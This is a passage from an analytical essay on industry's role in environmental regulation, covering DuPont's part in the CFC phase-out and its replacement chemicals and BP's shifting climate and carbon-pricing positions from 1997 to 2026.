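Other producers soon followed DuPont. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest CFC maker in West Germany, accepted an eventual phase-out after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and in April 1989 it brought its deadline forward to 1995. CFCs made up 0.5% of Hoechst's sales, an even smaller share than at DuPont. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster, but Britain, France and Spain wanted to wait until 2000.

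When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, the European Community proposed to end CFCs by 1997. DuPont doubted that this was possible. The American and Japanese governments preferred 2000, and the members agreed to that date. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments moved the date for most CFCs to 1996 with little argument, because users were finding alternatives faster than expected and new measurements showed worse ozone loss.

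By then DuPont wanted to end CFC production sooner than its own government did. It planned to stop in 1994, the year American car makers meant to start selling cars with air conditioners that ran on 134a. The car makers warned that 140 million existing cars would still need CFCs for servicing. The government feared a backlash from voters over repair bills and asked DuPont to continue production for another year, which embarrassed them both. The episode is good evidence that DuPont had accepted the end of CFCs. But DuPont had a replacement on the market by then, so stopping early cost it less than it would have in 1988 and may even have brought in business.

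HCFCs were another matter. They do some damage to ozone, but the 1987 treaty did not control them, and producers wanted to keep it that way for as long as they could. They argued that an early ban would put their investment at risk and that customers, with no safe long-term alternative, would hold on to their CFCs. This was a reasonable argument as well as a convenient one. Yet scientists were warning as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, the most important of these chemicals, might soon be unacceptable, and companies went on expanding production of it. The two schedules for industrialized countries moved at very different speeds:

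| Meeting | CFCs | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1999 | No controls |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Voluntary end by 2040, or by 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 for most | End by 2020, or 2030 for air conditioning in large buildings |
| Vienna, 1995 | No further change | End by 2020, with ten more years of supply for existing equipment |

The American delegation won the 2030 date in Copenhagen with French support. The two largest HCFC producers were DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem. Britain's ICI had put more of its money into HFCs and told the British government that switching to them early was feasible. Most European governments then called for faster cuts in HCFCs, while the United States, which had pressed a reluctant Europe to act on CFCs in the 1980s, asked for more time. Governments' views of what was technically possible followed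 their own producers' investment plans rather closely.

The companies that bought CFCs were harder for DuPont to influence. European makers of spray cans at first expected to switch to HCFC-22. Then Johnson Wax and Talbec chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised them as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry moved to hydrocarbons, which also turned out to be cheaper. Electronics companies had insisted that nothing could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean them, and other manufacturers changed their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a substitute.

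Refrigeration companies worked closely with their chemical suppliers and mostly waited for them to act. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. DuPont's advice therefore had the most influence on customers who already depended on the company, and that influence looks more like market power than authority.

### The technical panels

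The treaty's members needed the knowledge of industry engineers but did not want the engineers' employers to write the rules. They set up a technology panel under the UN Environment Programme and invited industry experts to serve on it in a technical role, not as representatives of their companies. The panel, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has specialist committees for fields such as foams and refrigeration.

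A government that wants an exemption to keep using a banned chemical, for example in asthma inhalers, nominates that use as essential. The experts examine whether health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and whether a workable alternative exists. They then publish a recommendation, and the member governments vote on it.

In its first report, in 1989, the panel judged that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. In its second, in 1991, it found that virtually all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997, and governments meeting in Copenhagen chose a date within that range. DuPont had asked in 1987 for a transition of 20 to 30 years, but the panel's engineers, some of them from industry, were now telling governments that most of the transition could be completed in less than ten.

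The panel could correct a company's claims partly because it drew on engineers from firms that used these chemicals as well as firms that sold them. At the London meeting, chemical companies lobbied to keep methyl chloroform, another solvent, out of the treaty. But electronics firms had already replaced much of their solvent, and the panel reported that 90% to 95% of such uses could end by 2000. Governments added methyl chloroform to the treaty.

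This arrangement resembles the delegated authority that Jessica Green describes. It gave industry experts a recognized role, but an engineer's opinion counted because panel colleagues from rival firms had tested it, and governments could still reject it. Companies kept lobbying their governments separately, which suggests they did not think a seat on the panel was enough.

Advice and decision were less clearly separated in 1995. Before the Vienna meeting, the panel reported that phasing out HCFCs by 2015 was technically feasible but would be unjustifiably costly, because refrigerators and air conditioners already in use would last well beyond that date. Engineers can judge how long equipment lasts, but whether the cost of scrapping it early is justified depends on how much one values the ozone saved, and they have no special authority on that. Governments followed the panel, and Greenpeace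 complained that they had put industry's needs first.

The panel has outlasted DuPont's role. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, member governments were still adjusting the panel's committees and asking it for reports in November 2026.

### The argument over replacements

In *Du Pont*, Greenpeace accused the company of first denying that CFCs did harm, then delaying controls, and finally trying to dominate the market for replacements that were also harmful. It quoted Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations for the 1987 treaty. Tolba had told *New Scientist* in June 1990 that the chemical industry supported the treaty because CFCs were no longer under patent and a worldwide phase-out gave companies an "equal opportunity to market new, more profitable compounds".

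Tolba's opinion deserves some weight because he had watched the companies at close range. But the original patents had expired in the 1940s, so their expiry alone can't explain why producers changed their minds in the late 1980s. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, so not every producer saw the opportunity he described. Falkner answers the charge of profiteering by arguing that the producers never found a solution in which everyone won. They fought regulation for more than ten years, lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to develop substitutes. DuPont's loss was smaller than this suggests, because its CFC business had earned little.

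Whether it is fair to say that DuPont replaced one harmful chemical with another depends on what the new chemicals are compared with. Kilogram for kilogram, HCFC-22 destroys about 5% as much ozone as the CFCs it replaced. HFC-134a destroys none, and it warms the climate roughly an eighth as much as CFC-12, the refrigerant it was designed to replace. The new chemicals were a better choice than CFCs in 1990.

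Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane do no harm to ozone and cause very little warming. They are flammable, and refrigerator manufacturers had rejected them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German company, to build ten refrigerators that used them. Larger German manufacturers campaigned against the design, then adopted it when customers wanted it. By 1996 refrigerators using hydrocarbons had 90% of the German household market, and Hoechst had lost business as a result.

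In the United States, safety regulations kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, and manufacturers sold machines containing HFC-134a and HCFCs as "CFC-free". Large commercial systems, which were most of the refrigeration market, also kept using the chemical industry's products in both the United States and Europe. Greenpeace's success showed that a campaign group and a failing manufacturer could be right about household refrigerators when the chemical companies were wrong, and this weakened the producers' claim to know best. But hydrocarbons would not necessarily work everywhere, because a leak from a supermarket's cooling system is a bigger fire hazard than one from a kitchen refrigerator.

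Greenpeace also objected that DuPont's promise to stop selling CFCs, repeated in a newspaper advertisement in April 1992, covered only the "US and other developed countries". The treaty allowed this because it gave developing countries until 2010 to give up CFCs. Many of their governments had insisted on extra time and money before they would join. But the treaty did not require DuPont to use the extra time. DuPont could have applied the principle it announced in 1988, that the harm required a total phase-out, to all its customers.

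### What happened to the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. These gases last a long time, so their levels in the atmosphere fall slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared.

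The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the American atmospheric agency NOAA.

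The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. It also quoted a scientist's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

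An exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Governments exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that industrial emissions are delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. Some of the exempt chemicals are used to make newer refrigerants, so the industry that supplied the replacements still contributes to ozone depletion.

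### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs addressed the ozone problem, so their use grew quickly. By 2016 consumption was rising by 10% to 15% a year, which would double it every five to seven years. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well, although they do not destroy ozone.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the schedule for cutting HFCs. Industrialized countries began in 2019 and must reach 85% cuts by 2036. Most developing countries must reach 80% by 2045, and a smaller group, including some of the hottest countries, has until 2047 to reach 85%. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat says annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and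 2050 without the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

DuPont no longer sold refrigerants when governments reached this agreement. It had spun off that business in July 2015, along with Teflon and several others, as a new company called Chemours. Chemours and its American competitor Honeywell had a newer family of refrigerants to sell, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days and cause very little warming. DuPont and Honeywell had jointly developed the best-known HFO for use in car air conditioning, and patents protected it.

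Both companies supported the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. It directs the EPA to reduce the production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036, in line with Kigali. Tom Carper, one of the bill's chief sponsors in the Senate, represented Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. The EPA then gave out most of the permits to make or import HFCs based on each company's past business and reserved a small share for newcomers. The law therefore gives existing companies the control over entry that Stigler described, while also cutting the use of powerful greenhouse gases.

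In 2025 the EPA began to reconsider a related rule that bars HFCs with a strong warming effect from many kinds of new equipment, and it proposed later deadlines for some uses, including supermarket refrigeration. The statutory limit on total HFC supply would keep tightening anyway, so a delay would leave more new machines dependent on a shrinking supply of refrigerant. Companies that had already built factories for the newer products also had a commercial reason to want the original dates. A producer's defense of the rule would therefore be weak evidence that it was acting on principle. By 1994 the same was true of DuPont's readiness to stop making CFCs.

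Some HFOs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and many fall within the broad definition of PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated compounds often called "forever chemicals". In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS across the European Union, and Chemours argued against including its refrigerants. There may be good technical reasons for an exemption, but the company's position again matches the one DuPont took on HCFCs, when it supported phasing out the old product but defended its replacement.

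### PFOA

DuPont behaved differently over another fluorinated chemical, PFOA, also known as C8, which it used to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1984, two years before it asked governments to limit CFCs as a precaution, the company found PFOA in local tap water. Managers met to discuss what to do, and DuPont kept using PFOA without warning the people who drank the water.

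In 1989 DuPont's new chief executive, Edgar Woolard, called for "corporate environmentalism". *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) concludes that the company changed a great deal afterwards and saved billions of dollars by using energy and materials more efficiently, but that its record remained poor in some areas. The most serious of these is PFOA.

The truth about the chemical PFOA came out mainly through lawsuits. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's allegations that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. Scientists appointed under a legal settlement later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 claims from people who said PFOA had made them ill.

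Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who studied DuPont's internal documents, argue that the company kept polluting because this was a rational choice given the chance that nobody would find out, not because it was ignorant or badly managed. They say it could do so because it controlled most of the information. With CFCs, by contrast, university chemists proposed the ozone theory, government scientists measured the damage, and anyone could compare DuPont's statements with published data. DuPont's conduct in 1988 was therefore good evidence of how it would respond to public findings about a small part of its business, but not of how it would treat findings that only it possessed.

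Congress still welcomed Chemours's support for the HFC law three years after the 2017 PFOA settlement, because legislators could see what the company stood to gain and did not have to rely on its good character. Chemours has not had the same deference on its own chemicals. DuPont had replaced PFOA with a compound called GenX, which turned up in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of a plant that Chemours now runs. When the EPA issued a health advisory for GenX in drinking water in 2022, Chemours challenged it in court.

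## BP: climate policy, "Beyond Petroleum" and the return to oil

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to give them up. British Petroleum earned nearly all its money from oil and gas in May 1997, when its chief executive, John Browne, said at Stanford University that it was time to act on climate change. BP later asked governments to put a price on carbon, spent $13 million to defeat one carbon-pricing proposal and helped to pass another. It also announced, then dropped, a plan to cut its oil and gas production by 40%.

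### The Stanford speech

In *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*, Browne (1997) accepted that there was "an effective consensus" among leading scientists that people were having a discernible influence on the climate. He stressed how much remained uncertain, but argued that companies and governments should consider policy once society took the possibility seriously, without waiting for conclusive proof. Most oil companies were still questioning the science and lobbying against regulation.

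Browne promised that BP would control its own emissions, fund more research, join projects to cut emissions in other countries, develop solar power and take part in the policy debate. He asked much less of governments. He preferred "market-based solutions" to regulation alone, wanted international agreements to give companies credit for emissions they cut abroad, and hoped for public support for solar power.

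He did not ask for a carbon price, which is a charge on greenhouse gas emissions set by a tax or by trading a limited number of permits. He also did not propose an emissions limit, a deadline or any law that would have bound BP. He rejected sudden restrictions on fossil fuels and said new energy sources would come on top of oil and gas, "not instead" of them. He expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million within ten years, and thought this growth would be very profitable for efficient companies.

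The published text of the speech does not call for immediate government regulation, although DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for...* says it did. In *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*, Murray (2022) asked Browne whether he would have welcomed more regulation in 1997, and he answered "Yes, probably". He explained that directors who act without a legal framework risk being accused of neglecting their shareholders.

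BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of American businesses that opposed early action on greenhouse gases. DeSmog dates the exit to just after the speech, though other accounts put it in 1996. Shell left in 1998, citing irreconcilable differences over emissions targets, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998). The coalition closed in 2002. BP's exit was a clearer break with the industry than anything Browne asked of governments, but the company stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, the main American oil lobby, which had also campaigned against climate measures.

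People who worked at BP disagree about Browne's motives. Tom Burke, a former head of Friends of the Earth whom Browne hired as an adviser, told DeSmog that Browne made "a genuine attempt" to change the company. Richard Ritchie, a political adviser at BP, thought Browne mainly wanted people to see BP as the greenest oil company, and pointed out that Browne never moved most of BP's money out of oil and gas.

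Steve Percy, who ran BP's American subsidiary at the time, gives the fullest account of the commercial reasoning in *BP's sustainability strategy* (Percy, 2013). He denies that altruism was a motive. BP had watched the public turn against tobacco companies and wanted to avoid the same reaction. It was struggling to recruit young engineers, who preferred computing and finance. It also expected that the first oil company to speak up would gain the most goodwill and a say in the rules. Percy adds that BP's support for cleaner gasoline and diesel pleased the American government and made its merger with the oil company Amoco less contentious. Browne may well have believed in the cause too, but on Percy's account the speech made commercial sense either way.

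### A trading scheme inside the company

In 1998 Browne promised to cut BP's greenhouse gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which worked with BP on the plan, praised this as double the cut that industrialized countries had agreed to in the Kyoto Protocol the previous December. But BP explained in a statement published by the National Academies that it counted only its direct emissions, in proportion to the share it owned of each operation. By the figures Browne gave at Stanford, BP's operations released about a tenth of the total carbon from its operations and products, so a 10% cut in operational emissions was equal to about 1% of the total.

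BP pursued the target through emissions trading, also called cap and trade. A central authority, usually a government but in this case BP's head office, limits total emissions and hands out permits that add up to the limit. Suppose a refinery can avoid a ton of emissions for $5, while an offshore platform would have to spend $40. If the refinery avoids an extra ton and sells its spare permit to the platform for $20, the refinery makes $15, the platform saves $20, and total emissions stay within the limit.

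Nicholls's *Oil firms learn trading lessons* describes how the scheme worked. BP tried it in 12 business units in 1998 and 1999 and extended it to the whole company in 2000. Head office lowered the cap by 2% each year. It divided the permits among the units mostly according to their past emissions, but asked some to make deeper cuts than others. The units traded permits for 7.2 million tonnes in all. Managers' emissions counted toward their pay.

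The units recorded their trades in shadow accounts, because real payments might have led tax authorities to suspect BP of shifting profits between countries. The average price rose from $7.60 a tonne in 2000 to $36 in 2001, because managers expected a permit shortage that never came.

BP met its target at the end of 2001, nine years early. A BP slide in EPA's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) shows the company's emissions falling from 95 million tonnes in 1998 to 81 million in 2001. Browne said the cuts had come at no net cost, according to ACHR News (2002).

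It is uncertain how much of this was due to trading. Mark Akhurst, BP's climate change manager, told Nicholls that the company would have taken longer without it. He also said that the scheme was a very good way to draw managers' attention to emissions, but that a market without real money could not discover a real price. Victor and House (2006), who interviewed managers and traders for *BPʹs emissions trading system*, which they described as the first independent study, also emphasized that no money had changed hands. If the cuts paid for themselves, managers had reason to make them without permits. BP's success is better evidence that the company had been wasting gas and energy than that a carbon price works.

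Other companies and governments still often pointed to BP's experience when they considered emissions trading schemes of their own, according to Stanford's summary of the study *BP's emissions trading system*. *UK’s controversial emissions market sees first trades* reports that BP joined the British government's voluntary scheme and made one of the scheme's first public trades, selling 1,000 credits to the minerals company Imerys. The European Union began compulsory trading in 2005. According to *Blueprint for Carbon Pricing Policy Design*, an internal BP memo of September 2018, the company had developed detailed principles for such systems and promoted them in Europe, Australia, the United States and China.

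Officials who had never run a carbon market had good reason to listen to BP, which had. David Hone of Shell, which ran a smaller voluntary scheme, told Nicholls that the experiment had won his company "a seat at the table". But both companies had an interest in how the European scheme was designed. It at first gave away nearly all its permits, mostly on the basis of past emissions, as BP had done internally. This method favors established polluters. By 2009, when permit prices were plunging and industrial groups were cashing in their permits, critics blamed BP as a key architect of the system, according to Carbon News' *BP accused of watering down EU green agenda* (2009).

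### "Beyond Petroleum"

In July 2000 BP replaced the shield on its filling stations with a green and yellow sunburst and adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". The advertising campaign reportedly cost about $200 million, more than four times the $45 million BP had paid in 1999 to take full control of Solarex, a solar panel maker. BP also bought Arco, the refiner that had backed California's gasoline rules, that year for about $27 billion in shares, roughly 600 times the price of the Solarex deal.

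BP had a large solar business for the time, and described itself as the world's largest manufacturer of solar panels. In 2005 it promised to invest $8 billion in alternative energy over ten years. That was about $800 million a year, or 6% of its capital spending at the time. BP spent the money, largely on wind and biofuels, but closed its solar business in 2011. The slogan "Beyond Petroleum" suggested that BP was leaving oil behind, which Browne had ruled out at Stanford.

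The rebranding also made BP's case depend partly on its general conduct. Browne had said in 1997 that the company's goal was to do no harm or damage to the natural environment. Three accidents followed within ten years of the new logo.

| Accident | Harm | Main penalties and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City refinery, March 2005 | An explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people | $50 million criminal fine and more than $70 million in workplace safety penalties |
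| Prudhoe Bay pipeline, Alaska, March 2006 | A corroded pipe leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil; nobody died | $20 million in a criminal case and a $25 million federal civil penalty |
| Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, Gulf of Mexico, April 2010 | A blowout killed 11 workers and released about 4 million barrels of oil | $4 billion in a criminal case and a civil settlement of about $20.8 billion |

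Federal investigators found that years of cost-cutting, by Amoco and then by BP, had left the Texas City refinery in a dangerous state. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had judged the safety of its refineries too much by its rate of personal injuries, such as falls, which gave little warning of an explosion. Browne had told his Stanford audience that "what gets measured gets managed", and BP had measured its carbon emissions more carefully than the condition of its equipment. After Deepwater Horizon, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and to obstructing Congress, and a federal judge found it grossly negligent. The disaster cost BP more than $65 billion.

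Percy writes that BP earned goodwill in 1997 and lost it through the accidents at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico. The accidents discredited the claim that BP was an unusually responsible company whose judgment on environmental questions deserved trust, though they didn't make its engineers wrong about how a carbon market works.

### Requests for a carbon price and methane rules

BP's calls for climate law became more specific after its reputation collapsed. According to the BP memo, the company strongly preferred permit trading to a carbon tax until about 2012. It then decided to accept either, because political resistance to trading was growing.

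In June 2015, six months before the Paris climate conference, BP and five other European companies (Shell, Total, Statoil, Eni and BG Group) signed a joint letter to United Nations climate officials. They asked governments to introduce carbon pricing where it did not exist and to build an international framework that could eventually connect national systems. They did not propose a specific price or endorse a particular bill in the letter. ExxonMobil and Chevron, the largest American oil companies, did not sign.

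The signatories could expect to gain from a moderate carbon price because they all sold natural gas. A gas-fired power station emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal-fired one, so the price would fall most heavily on coal, a competitor's product. The Paris Agreement let each country choose its own policies and did not require a carbon price.

According to Fortune (2015), BP left the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies, in March 2015. Critics said the group worked to deny climate change. But BP also tried privately to influence the details of carbon taxes. DeSmog's *BP and Shell ‘Shaped’ UK Carbon Tax Proposals, Private Emails Show* (2024) describes internal emails in which an industry group assured BP executives that they could help shape a 2018 report by Policy Exchange, a British think tank whose proposals the government later backed.

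In 2019 Susan Dio, the head of BP America, publicly asked the federal government to regulate methane from new and existing oil and gas sites. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and a ton of it warms the climate more than 80 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Gas loses much of its climate advantage over coal if enough of it leaks, so gas producers have a commercial reason to want a rule that makes everyone fix their leaks. A public relations firm made this argument in a presentation for BP, suggesting that the company advocate methane regulation to "advance and protect the role of gas", according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). BP had already set itself a methane limit of 0.2%, so a rule would probably have imposed higher costs on competitors that were less careful.

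The request conflicted with some of BP's lobbying. Unearthed's *Revealed*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, reported that BP had lobbied the Trump administration against an existing rule on methane leaks and flaring while promising to support sound methane regulation. BP may have sincerely wanted a different rule, but Dio was asking an administration that was dismantling methane rules to write stricter ones, so the request was unlikely to cost BP anything soon. The administration repealed the main federal methane standards in 2020, and Congress restored them in 2021.

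### Washington State

BP's commitment to a carbon price faced a harder test in Washington State, where it owned the largest oil refinery. Inside Climate News reconstructed the first part of the story from hundreds of emails it obtained through a public records request.

Governor Jay Inslee of Washington wanted the legislature to pass the country's first carbon tax in early 2018. His fellow Democrats controlled the state senate by one vote. In December 2017 his climate adviser, Chris Davis, approached BP because it had long said it favored carbon pricing. BP sent back 14 demands, including a rollback of the state's existing carbon rules and a ban on new ones.

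Legislators at least partly granted most of these requests. They cut the proposed tax nearly in half, capped it at $30 a ton (about 27 cents on a gallon of gasoline) and suspended the state's limits on large polluters. They also taxed fuel at the wholesale terminals, so refineries would not pay the tax on fuel they burned themselves. The bill barred cities and counties from adding their own carbon taxes. BP then asked that refineries be allowed to lower their tax by paying for projects such as forest conservation. It also wanted a ban on other local climate policies, because the county around its refinery had just set a goal of 100% renewable energy.

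Two hours before the main hearing, BP told Inslee's office that it would take no position. The bill died a vote or two short in the senate. BP's endorsement might have won those votes, but the bill also faced open opposition from farming and paper companies, and the Democrat who chaired the transportation committee objected that none of the tax revenue would go to roads.

Environmental groups then took a carbon fee to the voters as Initiative 1631. It would have started at $15 a ton in 2020 and risen by $2 a year plus inflation, with the revenue going to clean energy, forests and affected communities. The oil industry spent a state record $31.2 million against it, including $13 million from BP. In November 2018, 57% of voters rejected the fee.

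The Intercept's *BP Claims to Support Taxing Carbon* (2018) describes a letter in which BP's refinery manager gave the company's three reasons for opposing the fee: it exempted some of the state's largest industrial polluters, it did not override other state and local carbon rules, and it would make a good carbon pricing program harder to achieve later.

The complaint about exemptions was accurate, since the fee covered only about 80% of the state's emissions. But that spring, when the bill before the senate exempted the fuel that refineries and other industries burned on site, BP had not objected to exemptions on principle and had asked for further relief. Its real objection seems to have been that the fee exempted other large companies but made refineries pay.

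BP's argument against overlapping rules has more merit. In its 2018 memo, BP called the overlap "double regulation" and said it would make carbon pricing less efficient. Suppose a permit system caps emissions at 100 tons, and a separate fuel standard cuts 10 tons from transport. Other polluters buy the 10 permits that fuel suppliers no longer need, so total emissions stay at 100 tons and the fuel standard has added costs without reducing pollution. A carbon fee doesn't cap emissions, so the same standard would lower them by 10 tons. BP's argument was therefore strong when applied to extra rules on top of a permit system, but much weaker when applied to extra rules on top of the fee it was fighting.

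The level of the charge cannot have been BP's main problem, because the company was then backing a much higher carbon price of $40 a ton. That price was part of a national plan from the Climate Leadership Council, a coalition of companies and environmental groups. In exchange, the plan would have replaced other federal carbon rules and, as it then stood, protected oil companies from lawsuits over climate damage.

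In the memo, written seven weeks before the vote, BP's policy staff acknowledged that the company had tended to oppose or stay silent on carbon pricing bills it thought badly designed, without offering its own. As a result, some people believed that BP supported carbon pricing "in principle only". The staff recommended that BP start proposing alternatives. Five days after voters rejected the fee, BP's lobbyist sent Reuven Carlyle, the chair of the senate's environment committee, a draft law for a permit-trading system. BP told Inside Climate News that it was responding to legislators who thought trading had a better chance than a tax. That may be true, but the memo shows that the company was also concerned about its credibility.

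Carlyle soon called a small meeting to discuss what climate laws were possible. The only lobbyist invited worked for BP. The invitation is good evidence that BP had influence, but not that it had authority. Davis told Inside Climate News that the governor's office had wanted "any major business voice" from the companies the tax would cover, and that the office could not ignore BP because it had to count votes. BP had just shown that it could outspend everyone else in the state.

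In 2019 BP opposed a proposed low-carbon fuel standard for Washington, which would have required suppliers to reduce the emissions from gasoline and diesel. But the next year it bought advertisements for Carlyle's permit-trading bill. The Chronicle, a local newspaper, called this a significant change of strategy and gave the bill little chance of passing. BP also left three American trade groups over climate policy, according to Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing*. One was the Western States Petroleum Association, which had helped lead the campaign against the 2018 fee.

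The legislature passed a permit-trading law, the Climate Commitment Act, in April 2021 with BP's support. BP employee Marika Michaels collected the press coverage for her colleagues in *Washington State Stakeholder Feedback/Media Roundup* (Michaels 2021), which includes public thanks from Carlyle and another sponsor. She was naturally looking for praise, but she also included a radio reporter's remark that BP had chosen to "switch sides". BP was one of many supporters, and Democrats held a larger majority than in 2018.

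The law suited BP better than the fee had. According to an article that BP kept in its files, supporters of the trading plan thought it dropped many of the exemptions BP had complained about. The law gave refineries free permits for most of their own emissions in the early years, although suppliers still had to buy permits for the fuel they sold. It also stopped cities and counties from charging for carbon. BP had two decades of experience trading permits, which smaller fuel suppliers lacked.

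But BP did not get everything it wanted, because the legislature passed the low-carbon fuel standard in the same session. This time BP did not oppose it. "The state's chosen both, and we'll adapt to that market," said its lobbyist Tom Wolf. In 2018 BP had refused to support a tax because local governments might add other climate policies. Accepting both a trading law and a fuel standard was a concession, and it counts against the view that BP would always find a reason to reject whatever bill was proposed.

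BP then defended the law when opponents tried to repeal it. Permits sold for $48.50 a ton at the first auction in February 2023, more than three times the starting rate of the fee BP had fought, and critics blamed the system for high gasoline prices. In 2024 a repeal measure, Initiative 2117, reached the ballot. BP gave more than $2 million to the campaign against the measure, according to OPB's *Washington state's landmark climate law hangs in the balance this election* (2024). MyBellinghamNow's *Initiative to repeal Climate Commitment Act sees pushback from new coalition* also reports that BP said it had supported the law in 2021 and still did. About 62% of voters rejected the repeal.

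The political scientist Aseem Prakash told OPB that BP supported the law because it wanted regulatory certainty. BP had planned around the law and could take part in the permit auctions, so repeal might have wasted some of that planning. By 2024, supporting the law was cheaper for BP than supporting the fee would have been in 2018. Still, BP paid to keep a climate law at a time when it was weakening its own climate targets and many of its customers would have welcomed lower fuel prices.

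### The plan to shrink, and the return to oil

Bernard Looney became chief executive in February 2020 and set a goal of net zero emissions for BP by 2050. That August he announced that BP would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, stop exploring in new countries and increase low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year. No other major oil company had promised such a large cut in output. The plan left out the large volume of production BP had through its stake in Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. BP could also meet the target by selling oil fields to companies that would keep pumping, which would lower BP's emissions but not necessarily the world's.

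In February 2023, after a record profit of almost $28 billion for 2022, Looney reduced the planned cut to 25%. He resigned that September for failing to fully disclose relationships with colleagues, and his finance chief, Murray Auchincloss, replaced him. BP announced in 2024 that its output would grow through 2027, according to NRDC's *Unveiling Big Oil's Campaign of Lies*. In February 2025 Auchincloss presented what BP called a reset, which abandoned the planned cut.

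| Plan | Oil and gas output in 2030, barrels a day | Compared with 2019 | Planned spending on new energy, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million | 40% lower | About $5 billion by 2030 |
| February 2023 | About 2 million | 25% lower | $7 billion to $9 billion by 2030 |
| February 2025 | 2.3 million to 2.5 million | 4% to 12% lower | $1.5 billion to $2 billion |

The spending figures are only roughly comparable because BP's later totals include more kinds of business, such as vehicle charging and shops. The reset still cut planned spending on these businesses by more than $5 billion a year. BP raised investment in oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*, by the Australian shareholder advocacy group ACCR, puts the figure at $10.5 billion, or 75% of BP's total capital spending.

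BP has since moved further in this direction. Meg O'Neill became chief executive in April 2026, and from July she organized the company into two divisions, one that produces oil and gas and one that refines and sells fuel. Li Jia (2026) reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that solar and offshore wind had moved into a technology department. In July BP sold most of its portfolio of clean-energy start-ups. In October it warned of write-downs of $3 billion to $4.5 billion, mostly on low-carbon businesses, according to *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn* (Norman, 2026). These were in addition to the $4 billion to $5 billion of write-downs forecast for the last quarter of 2025.

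O'Neill is due to present her strategy on December 15, 2026. She has not favored oil assets in every case. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports that she has put BP's British North Sea fields up for sale, along with its American biogas business.

BP's support for carbon pricing lasted longer than its plan to produce less oil. In May 2025, three months after the reset, the company backed a 12-year extension of Britain's emissions trading system, to 2042, and asked the government to link it with the European one, according to S&P Global's *BP backs 12-year extension of UK ETS in consultation response*. BP had changed its strategy and its chief executive by then, but it still wanted a carbon market, as it had for most of the time since the late 1990s. This position cost BP fairly little, because it no longer had a refinery in Britain and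 it had a business trading permits. Its support for carbon markets is therefore weak evidence that it would support a law that seriously reduced demand for oil.

### Why BP retreated

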